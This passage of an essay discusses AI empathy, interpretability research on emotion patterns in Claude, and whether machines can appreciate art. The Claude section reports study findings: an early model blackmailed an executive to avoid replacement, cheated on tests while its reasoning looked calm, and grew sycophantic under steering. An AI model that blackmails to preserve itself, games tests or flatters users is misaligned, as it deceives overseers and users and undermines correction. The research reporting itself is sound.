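Rubin and colleagues kept the words the same and changed only the label. When the words differ too, a machine's better wording can outweigh the label, as it did with the crisis responders. Something similar seems to happen when people can choose who responds. In the experiments in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (January 2026), participants chose whether a person or a machine would respond to them, then rated the response. They chose a person in about 60% of trials, according to an earlier version, *The AI Empathy Choice Paradox*. Yet they rated the machine's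 responses as better and as making them feel more heard. *Do people want empathy from AI?*, an account of the same research, explains that some participants described real difficulties in their lives and received replies written for them.

Because people rated only the source they had chosen, some of the machine's lead could reflect when they chose it. For example, they may have kept their worst troubles, which are the hardest to answer well, for human readers. Participants also rated the machine's replies as more effortful, which seems to conflict with Perry's view. A long and careful reply may look like hard work even to someone who knows a machine wrote it in seconds. Still, BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI*, a press release about the research by Rubin and colleagues, reports that some participants would wait days or weeks for a person's reply when they could have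 had a machine's at once.

Longer conversations have received less attention. Ovsyannikova and colleagues mention an experiment, published by Annabell Ho and colleagues in 2018, in which people discussed their feelings for 25 minutes with a partner they believed to be either a person or a chatbot. Both groups benefited about equally. The partner was always a person, so the experiment tested the effect of the belief rather than a machine's abilities. Twenty-five minutes is also too short to test what Perry now thinks matters most, whether someone will still be there months later.

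### Emotion concepts inside Claude

Montemayor and colleagues assumed that machines have nothing that does the work of an emotion. Researchers at Anthropic have since looked for such a thing. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 words for emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character felt that emotion. They then recorded the network's activations as it processed the stories, and calculated a pattern for each emotion. For sadness, for example,

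pattern for "sad" = average activations in sad stories − average across all the emotions

The subtraction removes whatever all the stories have in common. The researchers also removed patterns that were prominent in unemotional texts, since those were probably unrelated to emotion.

To check that the patterns tracked meaning and not just emotional words, the researchers gave the model messages that differed only in a single number, such as the dose of Tylenol a user had taken for back pain. As the dose rose towards a dangerous level, the "afraid" pattern became more active and the "calm" pattern less active. Another test used 12 emotional situations. When a user's dog had died, the "sad" pattern became more active just before the model replied. The "loving" pattern was active in all 12 situations.

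The researchers then altered the patterns to test whether they had any effect. They asked the model to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, and gave each activity an Elo score, the rating used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored high, and helping to defraud elderly people scored low. Adding the "blissful" pattern while the model read an activity raised its score by an average of 212 points, and adding the "hostile" pattern lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen an activity half the time against some alternative, it would now choose that activity about 77% of the time with "blissful" added and 15% with "hostile".

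The patterns also affected behaviour. In one test, an early version of the model learned that it was about to be replaced and could stop this by blackmailing an executive. It blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. Adding the "desperate" pattern made blackmail more common, and adding the "calm" pattern made it less common.

Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" pattern made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, and reducing these patterns made it harsher. This result bears directly on empathic concern, since a person who loved her brother might well tell him that his business plan was hopeless. The "loving" pattern may therefore be closer to an agreeable manner than to love, just as the "sentiment neuron" may not have tracked exactly what people mean by sentiment.

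These results give some support to the idea that a machine can have states that serve some of the functions of emotions, but less to the idea that Claude has the same kind of state as a worried doctor. The patterns mostly represent whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. If Claude writes a story about a furious king, they represent the king's fury and may then return to Claude's own reactions. A person who has had bad news stays sad while reading a funny sentence, whereas a language model can reactivate the pattern later by attending to the earlier bad news. Sofroniew and colleagues found no mood that lasted in between, though their methods could have missed one.

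The results also don't show whether Claude feels anything. The same patterns represent the emotions of users, fictional characters and Claude, and few people would conclude that the network feels grief whenever it represents a grieving character. The patterns are organised much as psychologists organise human emotions, by how pleasant and how intense they are, but a network trained on human writing would probably learn that organisation whether or not it felt anything. Their influence on Claude's choices is also consistent with either possibility. People who think emotions are bodily states, involving things like heartbeat and hormones, will say that Claude has none, while those who think an emotion is whatever plays a certain role in guiding thought and action may say that it has something like one. Altering the patterns doesn't show which theory is right. Sofroniew and colleagues call what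 they found "functional emotions" and draw no conclusion about experience.

### When empathy for a machine is projection

People also feel sorry for machines. This is *projection* when they assume, without evidence, that the machine feels what they would feel themselves. A girl who brings her teddy bear in from the rain because she thinks it is cold is projecting, and nothing the bear does could show her that she is wrong.

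Some evidence is available to correct our guesses about Claude. Someone who watched the model fail a programming task repeatedly might guess that something like desperation was building up. This guess would match a pattern of internal activity associated with desperation, which became more active after each failure and subsided once a solution that cheated had passed the tests. Such a guess is cognitive empathy of a sort, though it attributes no feeling to the model. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the research for general readers, argues that people who refuse to describe models in such human terms will miss important behaviour. It also warns that attributing human emotions to models can lead to misplaced trust and excessive attachment.

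The usual signs of emotion can mislead in both directions. When researchers added the "desperate" pattern, the model cheated more, but its written reasoning sometimes stayed composed and methodical, so an observer who relied on its tone would have noticed nothing. The model can also express feelings that we have little reason to take at face value. When researchers asked how it felt that Anthropic might withdraw it, the version from before post-training answered that it had no strong fear of being shut down. The finished version answered that there was "something unsettling about obsolescence", and its "brooding" pattern was more active. A reader who pitied the finished version would be responding to a real difference inside the network, but post-training produced that difference, and neither answer shows that the model minded.

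Affective empathy is harder because there has to be a feeling to share. Even if Claude had feelings, we might find them as hard to imagine as those of Nagel's bat. Someone thinking about a model being withdrawn may imagine their own death, or being made redundant at fifty, but neither necessarily resembles anything in a system that holds many conversations at once and usually remembers none of them afterwards. Empathic concern is easier to justify, since people can reasonably avoid hurting a crab without knowing what, if anything, it feels. People start projecting when they move from "the 'desperate' pattern is active" to "it is suffering as I would".

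### Failures that belong to both sides

People usually blame a failed conversation between a person and a machine on the machine's lack of empathy. Psychologists have often explained difficulties between autistic and non-autistic people in the same one-sided way, by saying that autistic people lack a theory of mind. Damian Milton, a British sociologist who is himself autistic, rejected that explanation in *On the ontological status of autism* (2012), arguing that non-autistic people are often wildly wrong about what autistic people think and feel. Autistic people can find these mistaken attempts at empathy invasive, especially when nobody listens to their objections.

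Two people with different dispositions and ways of seeing the world can fail to understand each other. Milton calls this the *double empathy problem* and locates the failure in their interaction rather than in either person alone. Suppose an autistic woman at a party looks away from you because it helps her concentrate on what you are saying, and you decide that she is bored. When you leave, you tell her that you must have lunch some time, and she waits for you to suggest a date. Each of you has misread the other, but most people at the party share your habits, so they will probably think only she has a problem. Milton adds that many autistic people understand non-autistic society better than non-autistic people understand them, perhaps because they have to live in it.

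Milton was writing about human beings, who all have feelings, and the comparison doesn't imply that autistic people are like machines. But a person and a machine may also misunderstand each other. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot late at night that she can't face tomorrow. She means a presentation at work, but the chatbot sends her the number of a crisis line, and she thinks it wants to be rid of her. The chatbot has misread her despair, and she has read rejection into a reply that probably came from training it to be cautious. A better chatbot would have asked what was happening tomorrow, but that wouldn't stop her from later mistaking a cautious reply for a cold one, or a warm reply for a promise.

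The comparison is less exact for correcting the mistake. An autistic person can say that others have misread her, though Milton complains that those others often don't listen. The same complaint from a language model is weaker evidence, because the model learned to talk about feelings from people who had them, and later training changed what it says about its own. Milton also says that both people experience the breakdown, though non-autistic people find it stranger because it happens to them less often. In the chatbot's case, perhaps only the woman experiences anything. People and machines can fail to know each other's states even if the machine feels nothing, so cognitive empathy can still fail on both sides. Affective empathy can fail on both sides only if the machine has feelings that people fail to share.

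## Whether a machine can appreciate art

Many people feel that a poem, like a message of sympathy, is hollow unless its writer felt something. On 9 June 1949 Geoffrey Jefferson, the surgeon whose doubts about machines Turing later answered, told the Royal College of Surgeons that no machine would equal a brain until its own thoughts and feelings led it to write a sonnet or a concerto. A sonnet produced "by the chance fall of symbols" would not count, and the machine would also have to know that it had written the sonnet. Crosthwaite (2011), in *Clockwork Automata, Artificial Intelligence, and Why the Body of the Author Matters*, finds in this passage the idea that art is the privileged expression of a rich inner life.

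Jefferson's proof depends on what caused the sonnet. If two machines printed the same sonnet, only one that wrote it out of love or grief would pass, and nobody could tell which by reading it. Turing looked for proof in what the machine could say about its sonnet afterwards. He imagined an examiner asking whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line. The machine answers that it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Mr Pickwick, Dickens's genial hero, wouldn't mind the comparison. The machine replies that "a winter's day" means a typical one.

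Teachers use such questions to find out whether a student understands something or has only memorized it. Turing doubted that Jefferson would still dismiss the machine's answers as "an easy contrivance" if it could keep answering this well. The phrase better fits a machine that plays a recording of someone reading a sonnet.

A language model can now give answers like these, but it was trained on a lot of writing about that sonnet, so a modern examiner should use a newly written poem. Even then, good answers would show only that the machine understood the metre and what people associate with winter, not that it liked the poem, which Turing's examiner never asks about.

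Two days after Jefferson's lecture, Turing said in *The Times* that the comparison with human poets was a little unfair, because "a sonnet written by a machine will be better appreciated by another machine". In *Turing's shadow and foretaste* (Mcgann and Rovira, 2021), an exchange on an academic mailing list, Rovira objects that appreciation is an emotional response, which requires an organic body, and that nobody can understand a sonnet without appreciating it. The second claim is too strong, since a pupil who is bored by a sonnet can still explain why "a spring day" doesn't scan in place of "a summer's day".

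### Judgement without pleasure

Making art, judging it as other people do, and appreciating it are different abilities. An auctioneer may be able to predict a landscape's price and know that buyers will love the light on the water, without caring for any painting himself. A child who can't stop looking at the same landscape may have no idea what anyone else would think of it. Appreciating a work means enjoying it or being moved by it, and valuing it for the qualities that have this effect.

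In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), Immanuel Kant argued that when someone calls a thing beautiful, the judgement rests on the pleasure she takes in it, and no rule can prove the judgement correct. Kant said he would stop his ears if a friend cited famous critics to show that a play he disliked was good. The British philosopher Richard Wollheim later named a related idea the *acquaintance principle*. It holds that judgements of aesthetic value must rest on first-hand experience of the work, and that one person can't pass them on to another except within narrow limits.

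The principle seems too strict when applied to knowledge. No painting by the Greek artist Apelles survives, but ancient writers give us good reason to believe that he painted well. The principle is more plausible when applied to appreciation, since it would be odd to marvel at the brushwork of a picture that nobody has seen for two thousand years.

The principle doesn't obviously exclude machines. A language model that reads a new poem processes every word, so it isn't relying on someone else's report. It does rely on one when it knows a painting only from a description. But if first-hand experience has to include pleasure, as Kant's view suggests, reading the poem isn't enough.

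In 2004 the neurologist Timothy Griffiths and his colleagues described a radio announcer who, after a stroke, no longer felt the thrill that Rachmaninov's preludes used to give him, although he still heard music normally. Suppose the same thing happens to a music critic, and she tells nobody. She still notices that the slow movement drags and that the cellist is covering up a weak left hand, and her readers still enjoy the concerts she recommends. Kant would say that she no longer makes judgements of taste and only reports what would please others. She does seem to have lost her appreciation of music, but it would be harsh to say that she has lost her judgement.

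A critic who no longer enjoys music may struggle to judge a piece unlike anything she used to enjoy. She learned what to listen for through enjoying music, and now she can judge the new piece only by how closely it resembles the old ones. A machine that feels nothing has never enjoyed music, and has to learn from what people say about their enjoyment. The critic's case therefore shows that good judgement can outlast pleasure, but not that such judgement could develop if nobody had ever felt any.

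### Readers who preferred the machine's poems

Researchers have mostly tested whether people like what machines make. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, Porter and Machery (2024) took five poems by each of ten poets, from Chaucer to the living poet Dorothea Lasky, and the first five poems ChatGPT 3.5 generated in each poet's style. Each of 1,634 participants read one poet's five poems and the five imitations, and judged whether a person or a machine wrote each one. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, because they tended to attribute the machine's poems to people.

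In a second experiment, 696 people rated ten of the poems for 14 qualities, such as beauty and rhythm, on a seven-point scale. The machine's five poems scored about one point higher for overall quality than the five by the famous poets, and each scored higher than all five of theirs. Telling participants that a machine, rather than a person, had written the poems lowered their ratings by about 0.8 points.

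For *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, Davis (2024) read the whole collection and found hardly an original thought in ChatGPT's poems. One of them calls art a beacon of hope that "helps us to cope and to cope". Davis also showed that a simple rule could distinguish ChatGPT's poems from the human ones. It attributes a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas with one of two common rhyme schemes. The rule is right about 88% of the time, and nearly all the human poems it gets wrong are sonnets by Shakespeare.

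About 90% of the participants read poetry a few times a year or less. Porter and Machery suggest that they liked the machine's poems because these were easy to follow, and mistook the difficulty of the human poets' work for a machine's incoherence. Davis agrees, and thinks it may be reasonable to prefer a cheerful, shallow poem. He also recalls an experiment from the 1920s in which the critic I. A. Richards gave students thirteen poems without the poets' names. Several praised bombastic verse by Alfred Noyes, while one reader of a John Donne sonnet reported no reaction "except disgust". Readers who don't know who wrote a poem have long disagreed with critics, so the participants' preference for ChatGPT's poems is better evidence about readers than about ChatGPT.

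### What expert readers preferred

ChatGPT 3.5 is now an old model, and trained readers may be harder to please. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 writers, mostly from leading American writing programmes, and asked them to imitate celebrated authors such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie in up to 450 words. They gave the same task to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In another condition, for each of 30 authors, the researchers first trained ChatGPT further on everything that author had published. The 28 writers and 516 general readers then compared pairs of excerpts, one by a person and one by a machine, without knowing which was which. The table shows roughly how often they thought the machine's excerpt was better written.

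| Readers | Model given instructions only | Model trained on the author's books |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | 57% | 70% |

The figures in the middle column follow from the odds ratios that Chakrabarty and colleagues report. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), which seems to draw on the same writers and task, reports a sharper reversal. Its experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases before the extra training, and the machine's in 62% afterwards.

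The extra training removed many of the clichés that had put off the trained writers. A program that detects machine writing flagged 97% of the earlier excerpts but only 3% of the later ones. This is impressive, but the task suited a machine that had just studied an author's complete works. The human writers had to imitate another author's voice in about a page, which is not how they would choose to show their skill. The experiment also doesn't show that a machine could sustain such prose for a whole novel.

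The general readers also agreed little with one another about writing quality. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored about 0.1, while the trained writers scored 0.41 for the first set of excerpts and 0.67 for the second. A machine can't closely match the taste of general readers as a group if they agree this little.

### Believing that a person made it

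Knowing who made a work often changes how much people like it, just as knowing who offered sympathy changes how they receive it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites research in which 565 participants found identical paintings less beautiful and meaningful when they were labelled as AI-made. But in *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), labels naming a human or an AI writer made no reliable difference to how much 254 people enjoyed a story of about 200 words. Those who thought more effort had gone into the story enjoyed it more, even when it was labelled as AI-written. Effort may matter for pictures too. According to *Humans versus AI* (2023), viewers in an earlier study became less prejudiced against machine art after watching videos of robots making it.

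Outside laboratories, pictures often have no label, and people must decide who made them. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether humans or AI had made each of 50 pictures, 26 of which were made by AI. Participants could then name a favourite. The median participant got 60% right. People attributed their favourite to a human 76.6% of the time, while everyone else attributed the same pictures to a human 54.6% of the time. This happened as much with machine-made favourites as with human-made ones. Among those who most disliked AI art, 47% of the favourites were machine-made, and these people were more likely than others to believe that a person had made them.

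People may enjoy a picture more once they believe a person made it, or they may reason that a picture that moves them must have been made by somebody with feelings. Chen, Zhu and Zheng reanalysed Porter and Machery's data, in which participants rated each poem's quality before saying who wrote it. With each extra point for quality, participants were 11.5 percentage points more likely to call the poem human. The order of the questions fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first, since readers may have suspected a machine before they rated the poem.

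People are poor at telling from a work whether its maker felt anything, so Jefferson had good reason not to rely on the sonnet alone. *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias* (2024) reports that very empathic viewers might be slightly better than others at distinguishing human pictures from machine-made ones, but that even they did no better than chance.

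### Whether machines have tastes of their own

Machines can learn to judge art as people do. In 2023 Yuval Kirstain and colleagues recorded which pictures users of an image generator liked better. A model trained on these choices predicted new ones correctly 70.5% of the time, compared with 68% for human experts. For prose, Tuhin Chakrabarty, Philippe Laban and Chien-Sheng Wu assembled 4,729 judgements of writing quality in 2025. Most of the leading language models of the time matched these judgements barely more often than chance, but models the researchers trained for the task matched them 74% of the time. GPT-4o's judgement of cartoon captions likewise improved only when researchers trained it on readers' preferences.

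The agreement came largely from studying people's verdicts, so it is good evidence of predictive understanding but almost no evidence of appreciation. A music service may correctly predict that a man will play a certain song every night after his divorce, but that doesn't show that the song moves the service.

A harder test would use art newer than anything in the machine's training data. Researchers could train a model only on pictures and criticism from before 1870, then show it Impressionist paintings that most critics at first despised. If it picked out the ones that people later loved, it would have learned more than a list of past opinions. But it might still be predicting human pleasure without feeling any, as the critic did after her stroke.

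Better evidence of appreciation would be a preference that the machine hadn't copied from people. The preference should hold when someone rewords the question or swaps the order of the works, and it should affect what the machine chooses when nobody asks for a rating. A stylistic habit isn't enough. Davis noticed that all five of ChatGPT's imitations of T. S. Eliot contained "city" or "cityscape", but people also repeat words, such as "basically", without necessarily liking them.

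Models show some consistent preferences when they judge writing. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery and colleagues reported that models such as GPT-4 tended to favour their own summaries of news articles. Koki Wataoka and colleagues found that models acting as judges scored text higher than people did when the models found it more predictable, whoever had written it. Turing's joke about machine sonnets may therefore have been partly right. But summaries and chatbot answers are hardly art, and human readers also like predictable writing, if Porter and Machery are right about why people enjoyed ChatGPT's verses.

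Models also consistently prefer writing that they are told is human. Haverals (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, showed 556 people and 13 AI models passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau alongside versions by GPT-4, sometimes with the labels switched. The labels shifted people's judgements towards the supposedly human passage by 13.7 percentage points, and the models' by 34.3. In a second experiment, models marked down writing labelled as AI-generated regardless of which model had produced it. Haverals suggests that the models absorbed this bias from people during training. A model might therefore prefer another machine's sonnet only if it wasn't told who wrote it. Because labels sway the models so easily, their taste seems borrowed, though labels sway people too.

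### Whether meaning needs an author

Even if no machine appreciates its own sonnets, people may still wonder what there is in them to appreciate. In *Against Theory* (1982), the American critics Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels imagine someone walking on a beach who finds a stanza by Wordsworth in the sand. A wave then washes over the sand and leaves the next stanza. The walker can suppose that someone, perhaps even the sea, wrote the stanzas. If he doesn't, Knapp and Michaels argue, he should conclude that the marks only look like words, because words mean something only when someone means something by them.

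Crosthwaite discusses a version of this view that applies to machines. Infants want and dislike things before they can talk, and their words get their meaning partly from these earlier relations to the world. A program that only manipulates symbols has no such relations, though a robot that learned by moving, seeing and touching might. One of his examples is the Cybernetic Poet, a program by the inventor Ray Kurzweil that modelled the style of the poets whose work it was given. After analysing poems by John Keats and Wendy Dennis, it produced a haiku that mentions a soul and lips, though the program had neither: "You broke my soul / the juice of eternity, / the spirit of my lips."

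But the "I" of a poem often isn't the poet. The speaker of Robert Browning's "My Last Duchess," for example, is a duke who seems to have had his wife killed. Defenders of the author can reply that Browning meant us to suspect the duke, while nobody meant anything by the haiku.

In *The Intentional Fallacy* (1946), William Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley took the opposing view that a poem is made of public language, and that its author's intention is neither available nor desirable as a standard for judging it. Roland Barthes went further in *The Death of the Author* (1967), describing a text as a tissue of quotations whose unity lies in the reader. This description fits a language model's writing fairly well. Beardsley later pointed to a misprint about a man filled with "righteous indigestion", a phrase that nobody intended but that anyone who knows English can understand.

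Beardsley's misprint is good reason to think a sentence can have a meaning its producer never gave it. People gave the words their meanings, and a model that learned from those people inherits those meanings, much as SmartCredit's scores are about credit because it learned from human assessors. A wave has no such connection with English, so it is a poor analogy for a chatbot.

Readers often want more from a text than the meaning of its sentences. In 1995 Binjamin Wilkomirski published *Fragments*, which he presented as a memoir of his childhood in Nazi concentration camps. It won prizes, but investigators later established that he had spent the war in Switzerland. The sentences meant the same as before, but readers had valued the book as testimony, and they were right to stop valuing it that way. A machine's poem about surviving a camp would also fail as testimony, because the machine would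 not have lived through what it described.

Many of the writers Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed began to value writing for its process and intention instead of its quality after learning that they had preferred a machine's prose. Readers cared about testimony and candour long before machines could write, so the writers may have recognised something true, and not merely changed their standards to avoid an unwelcome result.

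There is often a person's intention behind a machine's work. People who make AI art generated the machine-made pictures in the online test and chose which ones to submit, somewhat as a photographer chooses one frame from a hundred. The Dadaists and William Burroughs composed texts by cutting up existing ones, and readers credit them with the results. The prose that won over the trained writers owed a lot to the novelists whose books the model was trained on. People can also admire things that weren't made to be admired, such as a shell or AlphaGo's 37th move, which the professional Go player Fan Hui called beautiful.

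Porter and Machery's poems are a harder case because nobody selected them. A reader can still enjoy their rhythm, notice how an image develops, and judge them good or bad as poems. But unless the machine has a life of its own to write about, she would be mistaken to admire the poet's courage, or to feel less alone because someone else had once been as unhappy as she is. People know almost nothing about what the painters at Lascaux intended some 17,000 years ago, but they can tell that someone there had watched bulls closely. A model can paint a convincing bull without having watched one, because it learned from pictures made by people who had.
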